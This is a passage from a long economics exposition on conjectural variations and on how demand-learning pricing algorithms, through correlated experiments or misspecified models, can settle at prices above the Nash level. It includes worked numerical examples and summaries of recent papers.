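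In the running example, consistency leads to the same price whether the firms choose prices or quantities. Perry's market, where consistency leads to a low price, differs from the example in that firms choose quantities and the products are identical. Müller and Normann's formulas separate the effects of these two differences. They measure the similarity of the products by a number θ, which is 0 for unrelated products and 1 for identical ones. In the running example θ is C/B, or 0.7. If the two firms chose quantities instead of prices, with the same customers and no costs, the consistent slope would be -0.41 instead of 0.41, and the price would still be 0.99.

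Expecting a rival to follow 41% of a price increase is equivalent to expecting it to offset 41% of an output cut. In both cases, the firm believes that raising its price by one unit will lose it 0.71 units of sales, so it chooses the same price and output.

Whether a price counts as collusive depends on whether the Nash benchmark has firms setting prices or quantities. In the example, consistent conjectures lead to a price of 0.99 in both cases. That is partly collusive compared with the Nash price of 0.77 when firms set prices, but unusually competitive compared with the Nash price of 1.23 when they set quantities.

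Similarity between the products drives the price down to cost. If θ rises from 0.7 to 0.99 while the price at which demand reaches zero stays at 3.33, the consistent slope in prices rises from 0.41 to 0.87. The firms then follow each other's price changes closely, yet the price falls from 0.99 to 0.22. When products are almost identical, a small price advantage attracts many customers, so undercutting is profitable even against a rival that matches most of the cut. The price that maximizes joint profit stays at 1.67. With linear demand and no costs, then, accurate beliefs about small price changes support moderately high prices when products differ and competitive prices when they are identical.

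### The timing objection

A conjecture describes how a rival would react, but in the basic model the two firms choose their prices once and at the same time. Neither can react to the other, so the only correct belief is that the rival's price will not respond, which means a slope of zero. Rasmusen objects that a firm in such a model believes in a reaction "for reasons outside the model". RBB Economics' *Conjectural Variations and Competition Policy* (2011), a report for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, cites Figuières and colleagues, who ask why a firm should think that its rival's choice depends on something the rival cannot observe.

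Requiring conjectures to be consistent does not remove the difficulty. Makowski's complaint about the "deus ex machina" applies here too. Makowski also rejects the widely repeated claim that "Bertrand" conjectures, the usual name for a slope of -1 in quantities, are locally rational. As RBB Economics explains the argument, the usual test checks whether the responding firm would want to leave its supposed new position, but not whether it would have moved there from its original one. Makowski shows that sometimes it would not have moved.

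Other critics returned to the Cournot equilibrium. *Reconsidering Cournot* (Daughety, 1985) derives the conjecture from an infinite regress, in which each firm considers how its rival reasons about it, and finds that the Cournot equilibrium is consistent. Lindh (1992) signals a similar return in the title *The inconsistency of consistent conjectures: Coming back to Cournot*.

### A repeated game in summary

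The usual reply is that real firms meet repeatedly, and the slope summarises how they respond over time. Sabourian (1987), in *Essays on non-Walrasian economics*, makes this precise. A conjectural model can be a static representation of a repeated game in which changing course is costly or firms respond instantly. Requiring the conjectures to be correct then means requiring subgame perfection, so that each firm would still want to carry out its planned response when the time came. There is generally a continuum of such equilibria.

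In Friedman and Mezzetti's (2002) model, as RBB Economics describes it, each firm believes that its rival reacts with a delay. It expects the rival's next price to be the rival's current price plus some fraction of its own latest price change. If the rival charges 10, the firm has just raised its price by 5 and the fraction is a half, the firm expects the rival to charge 12.5 next period. It chooses the price that maximises its discounted profit given this belief, and slowly revises the fraction as it watches its rival. Once prices stop moving, each firm correctly expects its rival's price to stay the same. The market can settle anywhere between perfect competition and full cooperation, depending on where it started. According to Thijssen's *Evolution of Conjectures in Cournot Oligopoly* (2002), the Nash equilibrium is always one of the stable outcomes under certain conditions, and more cooperative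 outcomes can be stable when the products are closer substitutes, up to full cooperation for perfect substitutes. With consistent conjectures, by contrast, prices for perfect substitutes fall to cost.

This reply has a price, which is easy to calculate in the example. Suppose a firm raises its price slightly for one period. Its current profit changes at the rate A - (2B - C)p. One period later its rival's price is higher by ν times the increase, which is worth C ν p to the firm, or δ C ν p today if it values next period's profit at δ per unit. At a resting point the two effects cancel, so

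p = A / (2B - C(1 + δν))

The delay replaces ν with δν. Firms that expect full matching charge 1.49 if δ is 0.9 and 1.05 if δ is 0.5. Firms that care only about the current period (δ = 0) charge the Nash price of 0.77, whatever they believe about later reactions.

If the belief in matching is defended as a summary of a repeated game, it requires patience and so loses its main advantage over the theory of punishment. Cho and Williams's firms maximise only current profit, so this defence cannot apply to them, and their belief in a reaction has to be a misreading of the data.

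The conjectured slope may also give the right price but misdescribe the reaction that sustains it. RBB Economics considers firms that sustain the monopoly outcome by threatening to return to competition forever. A conjectured slope of 1 reproduces that outcome exactly, but it implies that if one firm in the example cut its price from 1.67 to 1.08, its rival would match the cut. The rival would actually stay at 1.67 for one period and then charge 0.77.

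The theory of repeated games does not determine the slope either. RBB Economics reviews several attempts to derive one for firms that choose quantities. In Dockner's 1992 model, where changing output is costly, the equilibria correspond only to slopes of zero or below, so firms compete harder than in the Cournot equilibrium. Cabral's 1995 model uses severe temporary punishments and does produce collusion, but a δ of 0.5 corresponds to a slope of 2.7 and a δ of 0.9 to one of 4.4. A slope of 4.4 would mean that a rival responds to one extra unit of output with more than four of its own. Kalai and Stanford (1985) let each firm's output depend linearly on its rival's previous output. Among these strategies, only the repeated Cournot outcome is subgame perfect, but if firms react fast enough and do not correct very small losses, any outcome between competition and monopoly is possible.

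Müller and Normann point out that such models justify only the outcome and don't explain where the conjectures come from. Once the repeated game explains the price, the conjecture is a convenient label for that price. For a conjecture to explain anything by itself, the firm has to use it in its calculations, and it has to come from something other than the repeated game.

Hollway suggests that firms see their outputs move together and mistake the correlation for a reaction to their own decisions. Hollway calls this an econometric mistake and says that correlation and causation coincide only at the consistent conjecture. A program that fits a straight line to past prices could make the same mistake, even without a repeated game, if its price changes happened to coincide with its rival's.

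## Conjectures that arise from correlated price experiments

A seller can make the mistake Hollway describes without thinking about its rivals. In *Experimentation, Biased Learning, and Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, Light and Wang (2026) study sellers who only try to measure their own demand. They prove that these sellers can end up charging the same prices as firms that expect rivals to follow their price changes. The conjectured slope comes from how the sellers' price experiments happen to coincide.

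### The learning routine

Each seller sees its own price and its own sales, which also vary at random, and it may see the prices of some rivals. It keeps a focal price, which is its current idea of the best price, and works in batches of many periods:

1. In each period, the seller charges the focal price plus a small random amount. In the simplest version it either adds a fixed sum or adds nothing, as in an A/B test of two versions of a web page.
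2. At the end of the batch, it fits a straight line to its sales by least squares. The line depends on its own price and on any rival prices it sees.
3. It computes the price that would earn the most if the fitted line were correct.
4. It moves its focal price a fraction u of the way towards that price and starts the next batch.

Over time, the batches get longer and the price experiments get smaller. In 2015, Besbes and Zeevi analysed a similar routine for a single seller and found that a linear demand model can work well even when the true demand curve is not linear. A further problem with several sellers is that the model leaves out every rival whose price the seller does not see.

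### Omitted-variable bias in the example

Suppose both firms start at the Nash price of 0.77 and each experiments by charging 0.1 more in half of all periods. Neither sees the other's price, but their experiments are correlated. Firm 2 charges the higher price in 75% of the periods in which firm 1 does and in 25% of the others, so the correlation ρ between the experiments is 0.5.

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's average price | Firm 1's average sales |
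|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| 0.87 | 0.845 | 0.722 |

When firm 1 charges 0.1 more, its sales fall by 0.065 units. They would have fallen by 0.1, but firm 2's average price was also 0.05 higher, which shifted 0.035 units of sales to firm 1. Unaware of this, firm 1 concludes that raising its price by one unit reduces its sales by 0.65 units instead of 1, and calculates a best price of 0.99. Firm 2 makes the same mistake, so both firms raise their prices from the Nash price.

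This is omitted-variable bias, the error in an estimated effect when a cause that moves together with the measured one is left out of the model. To derive it in general, write each price as a focal price plus an experiment, p_i = P_i + x_i. The focal prices are constant within a batch, so only the experiments contribute to the fitted slope:

Cov(q_i, p_i) / Var(p_i) = -B + C Cov(x_i, x_j) / Var(x_i)

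The random variation in sales drops out because it is unrelated to the experiments. If both firms' experiments have the same variance, the last ratio is simply their correlation:

fitted slope = -B + C ρ

A firm with a conjectured slope of ν expects to lose B - Cν units of sales for each unit it raises its price, so these firms act as if ν = ρ. As the experiments get smaller, both prices approach the price implied by that slope, which is 1.05 when ρ = 0.5. If the firms always experiment in unison (ρ = 1), both prices approach 1.67, which maximizes joint profit.

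Both firms constantly experiment with their prices, but this does not expose the error because the results confirm what they believe. When firm 1 charges more, firm 2 also charges more on average, and the fitted line correctly predicts firm 1's average sales at both of its prices. The line mispredicts sales only when firm 1 changes its focal price, because firm 2 will not change its own in response. Companies randomise prices in experiments so that nothing else changes along with them, but here firm 1's random prices are correlated with firm 2's.

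If the variances differ, the ratio in the formula is ρ times the rival's standard deviation divided by the firm's own. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and firm 2's experiments have twice the standard deviation of firm 1's. Firm 1 then acts as if ν = 1 and firm 2 as if ν = 0.25. Their prices settle at 1.34 and 1.06, and their profits at 0.54 and 0.93. The firm with the smaller experiments is misled more and earns less than it would at the Nash price.

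The same error can arise with methods that don't fit straight lines. As Light and Wang explain, any method that learns from a seller's own data averages over other sellers' prices, which are missing from that data. If those prices tend to be higher when the seller's own price is higher, customers will seem less sensitive to the seller's price than they are.

### What the sellers see

With more than two sellers, a seller can have a different conjectured slope for each rival. Light and Wang collect these slopes in a conjecture matrix, whose entry ν_ij is the change in seller j's price that seller i implicitly expects when it raises its own price by one unit. The entry is zero if seller i sees j's price. Otherwise, it measures how well i's own price experiment predicts j's, after controlling for the experiments of the rivals whose prices i sees.

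If every seller sees every rival's price, the whole matrix is therefore zero, and prices approach the Nash level even when the experiments are correlated. In the example, a firm that records its rival's price can compare periods in which only its own price differed, and will find the true slope of -1. This fails only if the two firms always experiment in unison, because then there are no such periods. Light and Wang exclude that case by assumption.

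Regulators usually worry that visible prices help firms collude, since a firm can punish a rival's price cut only if it detects it. Hiding prices would make punishment harder, but it would also create the conditions for omitted-variable bias.

The matrix is also zero if the experiments are uncorrelated. Each seller then fits a demand curve that ignores its competitors, as a monopolist would, but still ends up at the Nash price. Its competitors' unseen prices still add noise to its sales, but they no longer bias its estimate of the slope.

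When sellers see some rivals and not others, prices can even fall below the Nash level. Light and Wang give an example with three small sellers and one major seller. The small sellers watch the major seller but not each other, while the major seller watches everyone. Every pair of experiments is positively correlated, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two small sellers and about 0.45 between each small seller and the major one. If two small sellers were linked only through the major seller, their correlation would be 0.45 squared, or 0.2. It is actually lower, so once a small seller allows for the major seller's price, the other small sellers' prices seem to move slightly against its own:

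ν_ij = (0.1 - 0.2) / (1 - 0.2) = -1/8

A small seller therefore overestimates how many customers a price increase would cost it, and charges too little.

To see how large this effect is in the running example, suppose each of the four sellers has the usual demand function, with the average price of its three rivals in place of p_j.

| What the sellers see | Small sellers' price | Major seller's price |
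|---|---|---|
| No one sees any rival | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Small sellers see the major one, which sees everyone | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Small sellers see the major one, which sees no one | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Everyone sees everyone | 0.77 | 0.77 |

As sellers get more information, prices can fall from 0.89 to 0.74, slightly below the Nash level, before rising to 0.77, so more information does not always bring prices closer to that level. The drop below the Nash level depends on the major seller watching the others' prices. If it does not, it makes the usual mistake of conjecturing a positive slope, and its own price rises to 0.91. The drop also depends on the small sellers' prices having little correlation apart from the major seller's influence. If shared pricing software raised that correlation above 0.2, the small sellers' conjectured slopes would be positive again.

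A seller cannot easily tell whether it would gain from watching its rivals' prices. In one of Light and Wang's two-seller examples, seller 1 earns 882 when it is unaware of its rival's price and would earn 826 if it recorded that price. When the products compete less and the bias is larger, recording the rival's price raises seller 1's revenue slightly, from 389.4 to 390.6. In both cases, the rival already sees seller 1's price.

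The same thing happens in the running example if firm 2 sees firm 1's price but firm 1 does not see firm 2's. Firm 1 then earns more than at the Nash price if its accidental slope is between 0 and 0.61. It earns most at 0.35, which is the slope of firm 2's best reply, so the bias there happens to give firm 1 a correct idea of how firm 2 will respond. An owner who judged the software by its profits might therefore see no reason to pay for data on competitors.

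### How well documented is the correlation?

The size of the effect depends on ρ, which Light and Wang do not measure. They suggest measuring it in real markets as future work. Meanwhile, they give several reasons to expect a positive correlation:

- Marketplaces limit how often programs can send requests, so programs may save up their price changes and send them in batches at the same times of day.
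- Many sellers use pricing software from other companies, which may update all their clients' prices on a common schedule.
- When demand shifts across a market, many programs may start exploring more at the same time.
- Platforms hold sales events such as Black Friday, when many sellers cut their prices together.

Amazon does limit requests. Its *Usage Plans and Rate Limits* describes a token bucket, in which each request uses a token from an allowance that refills over time. The limits depend on factors such as the seller's account and the application that sends the requests. Amazon also recommends batch operations as a way to send fewer requests, and has announced subscription fees for outside developers from January 31, 2026. These policies encourage batching, but they do not show that different sellers' batches coincide. Each seller's allowance refills separately, which gives sellers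 no reason to act at the same moment. Light and Wang cite a 2016 study by Chen, Mislove and Wilson, *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, for batch repricing in practice.

The evidence for common schedules is better in pricing software. Light and Wang cite Musolff's finding that repricing tools on Amazon often raise prices at night, when few people are shopping. But Musolff, in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, describes these "resets" as a deliberate strategy that sellers use in the hope that competitors will follow, and finds that competitors do. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals' prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted the strategy. A seller who expects to be followed in such a market is at least partly right, whereas the sellers in Light and Wang's model are not followed at all. Musolff also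 finds that the price cycles produced by resetting are still relatively rare.

For sales events, Light and Wang cite a randomised promotion on the Chinese marketplace Alibaba that involved more than 100 million customers, so platforms can evidently change many prices at once. But the model assumes that experiments are unrelated to random changes in demand, which is doubtful for sales events and nightly resets. Prices are low on Black Friday, when unusually many people are shopping, and high at night, when few are. A program that ignored this would overestimate how sensitive customers are to price, which would push its price down. In the example, suppose both firms always cut their prices by 0.1 together, and each event also adds 0.1 to demand. The fitted slope is then -1.3, compared with -0.3 without the change in demand and a true slope of -1. A seller would have to correct for the time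 of day and the season before the upward bias could dominate.

The prices must also move in the same direction, not just at the same time. Suppose two programs experiment only in shared time windows that cover half of all periods, and each tosses its own coin in each of those periods. If each program adds 0.1 on heads and changes nothing on tails, ν is 1/3 and prices approach 0.94. The price changes are correlated because neither program raises its price outside the windows. If each program instead subtracts 0.1 on tails, the correlation is zero and prices approach the Nash level, even though the timing is the same. Common schedules therefore matter most for programs that always experiment in one direction, as in the simplest version of the routine.

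The other requirement is that sellers do not see all the prices that matter, but many pricing tools track competitors. Light and Wang reply that sellers often cannot tell whether a rival's price is an experiment, and that an Amazon seller also competes with other websites and local shops. Failing to recognise experiments should not matter much, since in their model it is enough to include the rival's price in the regression, whatever the reason for it. Competitors outside the platform make complete data harder to get, which is a more serious problem. But they are also less likely to share the seller's software or schedule, so their experiments may well be uncorrelated with the seller's own.

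If the correlation does turn out to matter, a platform that runs price experiments for its sellers could remove it fairly easily by drawing each seller's experiments independently. Light and Wang describe the design of experiments as a way to influence prices, and note that a platform or software company that deliberately used it for this purpose would face separate legal questions.

### When the prices settle

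In Light and Wang's main theorem, prices converge if three conditions hold. First, the experiments must shrink slowly enough, relative to the growing batches, for the data to remain informative. Second, the sellers must estimate that higher prices lose them customers, which in the example means that B - Cρ is positive. Third, the price a seller calculates as best must not react too strongly to current prices. If each seller's current price is raised by one unit, one at a time, the absolute changes in the calculated price must sum to less than 1, and this must be true for every seller's calculation.

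With linear demand and no negative conjectured slopes, this last condition becomes

sum over all rivals j of (1 + 3ν_ij) C_ij < 2B_i

where B_i is the effect of seller i's own price on its sales and C_ij the effect of rival j's price. With independent experiments, it only requires that a seller's own price affect its sales more than half as much as all its rivals' prices combined. In the two-firm example it becomes (1 + 3ρ) × 0.7 < 2, so ρ has to be below about 0.62.

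Light and Wang also treat logit demand, a standard model in which each customer either buys from one of the sellers or buys nothing, and is more likely to choose a seller with a low price. If customers are equally sensitive to every seller's price and the conjectured slopes are zero, the condition holds as long as no seller's market share can reach 60%. With other slopes the condition has to be checked case by case, but small market shares make it easier to satisfy.

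The limit of 0.62 in the example does not depend on u, the fraction of the way that a firm moves towards its calculated price, but u can determine whether the two firms' prices converge. Suppose ρ = 1 and the prices are 1.70 and 1.64, slightly to either side of the joint-profit price. Firm 1 sells less than firm 2, and because both firms think customers hardly react to price, they respond strongly to this difference in sales. Firm 1 calculates a best price of 1.60 and firm 2 one of 1.74. If both move all the way to these prices (u = 1), the gap between their prices changes sign and grows from 0.06 to 0.14, and in the next round it grows to 0.33. If they move only halfway (u = 0.5), the gap shrinks to 0.04.

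In general, each round multiplies the gap between the two prices by

1 - u - u C(1 + ρ) / (2(B - Cρ))

and multiplies the distance of their average from the equilibrium price by

1 - u + u C(1 - ρ) / (2(B - Cρ))

For any ρ from 0 to 1, the second number is at least 0 and below 1, so the average converges. The gap closes only if the first number is above -1. With full steps (u = 1), this requires ρ to be below 0.62, which matches Light and Wang's condition. At ρ = 0.8 the firms must move less than 82% of the way, and at ρ = 1 less than 60%. Steps below 60% therefore work for every ρ from 0 to 1.

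The condition in Light and Wang's main theorem is sufficient but not necessary for convergence, and these cautious learners do not meet it when ρ is above 0.62. Another of their theorems shows that, even without the condition, actual prices eventually follow the path they would take if the sellers' estimates contained no random error. In the example, that path leads to the equilibrium whenever u is below 0.6, so actual prices get there too. If firms take full steps at a higher ρ, their prices swing back and forth until they reach the minimum and maximum the firms have set. Full-step learners can settle at a price no higher than about 1.15. Learners need both highly correlated experiments and small steps to get close to 1.67.

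Convergence is slow. Light and Wang prove that after T periods the expected squared distance from the equilibrium price is of order T^(-1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. The typical distance therefore shrinks like T^(-1/4), and halving it takes about 16 times as many periods. Experimenting with larger price changes would make the slope easier to estimate, but it would also take the seller further from its best price and, when demand is curved, make the straight line a worse approximation. This rate is fast enough for a program that changes its price every few minutes, but if the program changes it once a day, demand and competitors will probably have changed long before the price converges.

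The guarantee also requires each seller to fit its line only to the latest batch, in which the focal prices are constant. A seller who kept older data would also be comparing periods before and after both firms changed their focal prices, which can distort the slope even when the experiments are independent.

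## Collusive prices after independent experiments

Many firms estimate demand from their whole price history, not just from the latest experiment. If two firms' prices have both risen over the years, that history can cause the same omitted-variable bias as correlated experiments, even if the firms experimented independently.

### Learning from a wrong demand model

Alan Kirman studied firms of this kind in 1975. *The Long Run Outcomes and Global Dynamics of a Duopoly Game* (Bischi, Chiarella and Kopel, 2004) describes his model, in which two firms do not realise that their demand depends on each other's actions. Each firm estimates a demand model that leaves out its rival, picks the action it expects to be most profitable in the next period, and then re-estimates the model. The firms may never reach the equilibrium of the true market, and where they end up can depend on where they started.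 Kirman later wrote that in a sense "the model learns from the agents", because the firms' beliefs determine the prices that generate their data.

Kirman thought it reasonable for firms to ignore their rivals' prices, since collecting them takes too much effort when there are many firms. Specialists in revenue management conjectured that a model containing only a firm's own price might still account for competition, because its data come from a competitive market. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) examines this idea with two sellers. Depending on what the sellers know and how they estimate demand, prices can converge to the Nash price, to the joint-profit price, or to one of many other limits that depend on the initial conditions.

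A short history is enough to fix the price. Suppose the two firms in the running example start with these three periods:

| Period | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's sales | Firm 2's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.785 | 0.615 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.615 | 0.785 |

A straight line through firm 1's three prices and sales has a slope of -0.65, and the best price on that line is 1.05. Firm 2 gets the same result. When both charge 1.05, each sells 0.685 units, exactly the quantity on its line, so neither changes its estimate and both keep charging 1.05. A similar history with lower, negatively correlated prices would keep both firms at 0.61, below the Nash price of 0.77.

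This construction identifies prices that can last, but it requires someone to choose the history. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu study which price emerges when the firms' early prices are random and independent.

### How independent trials lead to common movement

In the model, each firm first charges random prices around some average for K periods, independently of its rivals. This exploration phase can also represent years of manual pricing before the firm bought its software. After the experiments stop, each firm fits a straight line to all its past prices and sales in every period, and charges the price that would earn the most if that line were correct.

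When both phases are long, random fluctuations average out and prices follow a path given by differential equations. Time is measured by τ, the total number of periods so far divided by K, so τ is 1 when the experiments end. U_i is the average of all the prices firm i has charged. V_ii measures how much firm i's prices have varied in total, and V_ij how much the two firms' prices have varied together. For two firms whose prices stay within the permitted range, the equations are

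ν_i = V_ij / V_ii

P_i = (A + C(U_j - ν_i U_i)) / (2(B - C ν_i))

dU_i/dτ = (P_i - U_i) / τ

dV_ij/dτ = (P_i - U_i)(P_j - U_j)

with V_ii following the last equation for j = i. The first line is the omitted-variable bias, written as a conjectured slope. The second is the price of a firm with that slope, and the other two update the price history.

Because the experiments were independent, V_ij and ν_i are zero at first. Each firm therefore charges its true best reply to its rival's average price. If both explored around 1.2, both now charge 0.92. These prices are well below both firms' averages, so V_ij starts to grow. Because both firms cut their prices at the same time, each wins fewer customers than it expected and concludes that customers care little about price. Both firms then raise their prices again.

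The outcome depends on whether both firms first move in the same direction. Baek and colleagues call the sets of starting averages that lead to this best-response cones, because they form two wedges that meet at the Nash price. In the upper cone, each firm's average is above its best reply to the other's average, and in the lower cone, each is below. Starting averages of 1.2 and 1.0 are in the upper cone, since firm 1's best reply is 0.85 and firm 2's is 0.92. Averages of 1.2 and 0.8 are outside both cones, since firm 1 would cut its price and firm 2 would raise it.

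Once both prices are below their averages, neither can be the first to rise above its average again. Suppose firm 1's price has just climbed back to its average. Charging that price changes neither firm 1's average nor its fitted slope, but firm 2 is still charging less than its own average, so the average rival price reflected in firm 1's data keeps falling. This lowers firm 1's estimate of demand and pushes its price back down. The same argument works in reverse in the lower cone. The two firms therefore stay on the same side of their averages, and V_ij never shrinks.

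A positive V_ij makes each firm charge more than its best reply to its rival's average price. Prices cannot settle below the Nash level, because the firm with the lower price would then have a best reply above its own price and would keep raising it. Baek and colleagues prove that from every start in the upper cone, prices are above the Nash level throughout the second phase. From the lower cone, prices exceed that level after a while.

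In a duopoly, the cones cover at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting averages, and at least 32.5% with the running example's demand. Starting averages outside the cones can also lead to high prices. From any pair of independent starting averages, the two firms' prices converge to a point inside a cone or on its edge. If the firms later explore again around prices inside a cone, their prices end up above the Nash level. This is not guaranteed on the edges, which include the Nash price.

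### Where prices stop

Baek and colleagues calculate the final price for firms that explore around the same average price, in the limit where the exploration noise vanishes and the second phase is very long. If the average is between the Nash price and the joint-profit price, the final price equals that average. If it is below the Nash price or above the joint-profit price, both firms end up at the joint-profit price.

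This happens because, with little exploration noise, even a small common price movement produces a large conjectured slope. Firms that start at 1.2 need a slope of 0.67 to stay there, and a brief price cut by both is enough to create it. Firms that start below the Nash price first raise their prices, which increases the slope and makes a still higher price look best, and so on. No positive slope would make them stop below the Nash price, so they continue until the slope is close to 1. Firms that start above the joint-profit price lower their prices and have no reason to stop before reaching that price, because the slope cannot exceed 1.

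With a small but positive amount of noise the results are similar. If the standard deviation of the experiments is 0.05, the equations give these prices for the running example:

| Average price during exploration | First price afterwards | Final price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.71 | about 1.66 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | about 1.15 |

The firms that started with the lower prices end up with the higher ones. They also get there fast, passing 1.5 before the second phase is a fifth as long as the first. (These figures leave out a price cap of A/B that the theorem assumes. The cap ensures that no firm's expected sales can be negative, but in the running example it would stop prices at 1. It does not restrict the joint-profit price if C is at most half of B.)

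Real firms have less data than the theory assumes, and chance matters most near the Nash price. Baek and colleagues simulated two firms with C = 0.5, for which the Nash price is 0.67 and the joint-profit price is 1. In each of 2,500 runs, both firms experimented with prices around 0.66 for 100 periods, then set prices using estimates for 9,900 periods. About a quarter of the runs stayed near the Nash price, and the rest ended close to the joint-profit price. More exploration noise moves prices towards the Nash price because it gives each firm more data in which its own price varied independently.

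The effect can occur with more than two firms, but it depends on firms starting at similar prices. In calculations with ten firms, Baek and colleagues drew the starting averages from a common price range and varied that range. The average final price was above the Nash level for 79% of the ranges. The lowest average was 0.65, just below the Nash price, and the highest reached the joint-profit price. Similar starting prices should be common if firms set their early prices by looking at the market, as seems likely.

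### A simulation with Boston rents

To test whether this also happens when firms differ, Baek and colleagues simulated a rental market using census data for central Boston. It has 801 representative homes, each treated as a separate firm, and 920 representative households that differ in income and preferences. Each landlord explores for 50 periods, then spends 450 periods setting rent by estimating demand with a curved model that ignores other landlords' rents.

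Rents ended above the Nash level for most starting levels between 20% below and 30% above it. The increase was smallest when landlords explored close to the Nash level and larger when they explored further above or below it, as the theory predicts. In a second experiment, landlords started 20% above or below the Nash level. The typical rent was above that level after five periods of pricing by estimation, and most of the increase came within the first 50 periods.

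The simulation does not show that software has raised rents in Boston. Each landlord's costs in the model are chosen so that actual rents equal the Nash level. If actual rents were already partly collusive, the competitive benchmark would be too high. The time scale is also a problem. If landlords revised their rents once a month, 50 periods of exploration alone would take more than four years.

### What happens if experiments continue

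Light and Wang find that sellers who keep experimenting independently reach the Nash price. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi find the same for sellers who ignore competitors but use their whole price history, as sellers do in Baek and colleagues' model. These results do not contradict the high prices described above, because the sellers who charge those prices stop experimenting.

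Independent experiments of constant size keep adding to V_ii, but on average they add nothing to V_ij, which grows only while the two prices drift together. Once the drift slows, ν_i = V_ij / V_ii falls towards zero, and prices fall towards the Nash level. If the experiments stop, V_ii also stops growing when prices settle, and the conjectured slope stops changing.

Wu and Zeevi's proof requires the experiments to be large relative to the effect of competitors' prices. This condition seems much stricter than necessary. In 18 simulated settings that violated it by a factor of 10 to 100, prices still approached the Nash level at the predicted speed.

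For firms that keep all their data, however, the size of the experiments matters almost as much as whether they continue, because small experiments can take extremely long to correct the error. If the firms that started at 0.6 never stop experimenting and keep the standard deviation at 0.05, adding these experiments to the equations gives a price of about 1.4 after 100 times the length of the initial phase, and about 1.25 after 1,000 times. The correction is slow because the firms' prices fall together, which keeps V_ij growing. Light and Wang's sellers avoid this problem by discarding old data.

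A firm can shrink its experiments gradually, a middle course between constant experimentation and none that usually works well for a monopolist. Wu and Zeevi show that the total variation in a seller's prices must grow slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of periods, or random demand will permanently distort its estimates. But if total variation grows much more slowly than the number of periods, average prices settle at a level that differs from run to run. With two sellers, the limiting conditions are two equations in four unknowns (two prices and two conjectured slopes), so they allow a continuum of outcomes.

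Which of these outcomes occurs depends on how the sellers experiment. When two simulated sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, most runs ended above the Nash price. When one reduced its experiments much more slowly than the other, prices clustered around the Nash level. Wu and Zeevi conclude that collusive outcomes are brittle because sellers are unlikely to choose matching rates without coordinating. They may underestimate how often firms buy the same software with the same default settings.

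Two firms that keep experimenting can still reach high prices if something else links them. According to Baek and colleagues, *Driven to Collusion* (Yang, Gao and Wang, 2026) finds that independent experiments alone lead to the Nash price, but that prices rise above it if firms also imitate each other's prices. This is plausible, because an imitator changes its own price when its rival experiments. A firm may therefore be partly right to believe that its rival follows its price.

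In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2025), Lin and Sarıtaç study two firms that each omit the other's price from their regressions. They derive a stability condition that guarantees convergence to the Nash equilibrium, so ignoring rivals does not by itself raise prices. Baek and colleagues report that Lin and Sarıtaç also trace high prices to correlated exploration and to differences in how quickly the firms' algorithms respond.

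### Would firms stop experimenting?

Wu and Zeevi argue that sellers have reason to keep experimenting. If one seller's prices vary much more than everyone else's, that seller learns its true slope and can choose the best reply to its rivals' average prices, while the others generally keep making costly errors. Each seller therefore wants to experiment more than its rivals, and the only reliable protection is to experiment at a constant rate forever. This lowers profit, and in the running example, experiments with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduce a firm's average profit by 0.01 per period.

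A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its model can avoid most of this cost by shrinking its experiments over time, and still learn the true demand. Wu and Zeevi therefore treat the choice of model as a game in which each seller decides whether to include its rivals' prices. Including them is always the better choice, and when every seller does so, prices converge to the Nash level.

This conclusion depends on the profit that the game assigns to sellers who ignore each other. It uses what they would earn if they experimented for ever, which is slightly below the Nash profit. If two firms instead stop experimenting and their prices stay fixed at 1.15, each earns 0.75, compared with 0.59 at the Nash price. Either firm could earn another 0.06 by cutting its price to 0.90, but it would have to know that the cut was profitable. Regret, Wu and Zeevi's measure of lost profit, includes this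 forgone 0.06 but not the 0.16 that each firm has gained over the Nash profit.

Frozen prices are less likely to last when some competitors use a different learning method. *Learning Cycles in Bertrand Competition with Differentiated Commodities and Competing Learning Rules* (Anufriev, Kopányi and Tuinstra, 2012) studies markets where some firms fit a demand line and others use gradient learning. A gradient learner knows how a small change in its current price would affect its profit, and moves its price in the profitable direction. As long as their prices settle down, gradient learners typically earn more than the average firm that fits a line, so firms that fit a line have a reason to switch. But as more firms switch, gradient learning can become unstable and its profits can fall, so some firms switch back.

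### A conjecture supported by old data

The frozen prices are conjectural equilibria in Wellman and Hu's sense if we treat a firm's own sales as the outcome it observes. Each firm's conjecture is its fitted demand line. The firm charges the best price on that line and, apart from random variation in demand, sells what the line predicts. Anufriev and colleagues call this state a self-sustaining equilibrium, Brousseau and Kirman's term for a state in which perceived and actual demand are equal at the price charged.

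At a frozen price of 1.15, each firm's fitted line implies that the rival would follow 62% of any price change. Better statistics within the same model would not correct this error. In *Convergence of Bayesian learning to general equilibrium in mis-specified models*, sellers believe that sales depend only on their own price, and they update their beliefs about demand by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. Bayes' rule can only shift probability among the demand curves a seller considers possible, and none of these curves includes a rival's price. Baek and colleagues show that the price path in their own model also arises if the firms are Bayesian and have suitable initial beliefs instead of exploration data.

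These firms already have data that contradict their conjecture, unlike Light and Wang's sellers, whose correlated experiments keep producing the same wrong slope. The firms explored independently, so the exploration data alone would give a slope close to the true value of -1. The estimated slope at the frozen price of 1.15 is -0.57 only because the regression combines those data with later periods in which both prices moved together. The outcome can still be a conjectural equilibrium, because the definition requires the conjecture to match only the outcome at the current price. A firm that fitted the two phases separately would notice the discrepancy without new experiments, and could then work out that it would gain by undercutting.

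## When mutual revision of conjectures converges

A firm's response to a rival's price change depends on its own conjecture. So when two firms test and correct their conjectures, each firm's correction makes the other's latest finding out of date.

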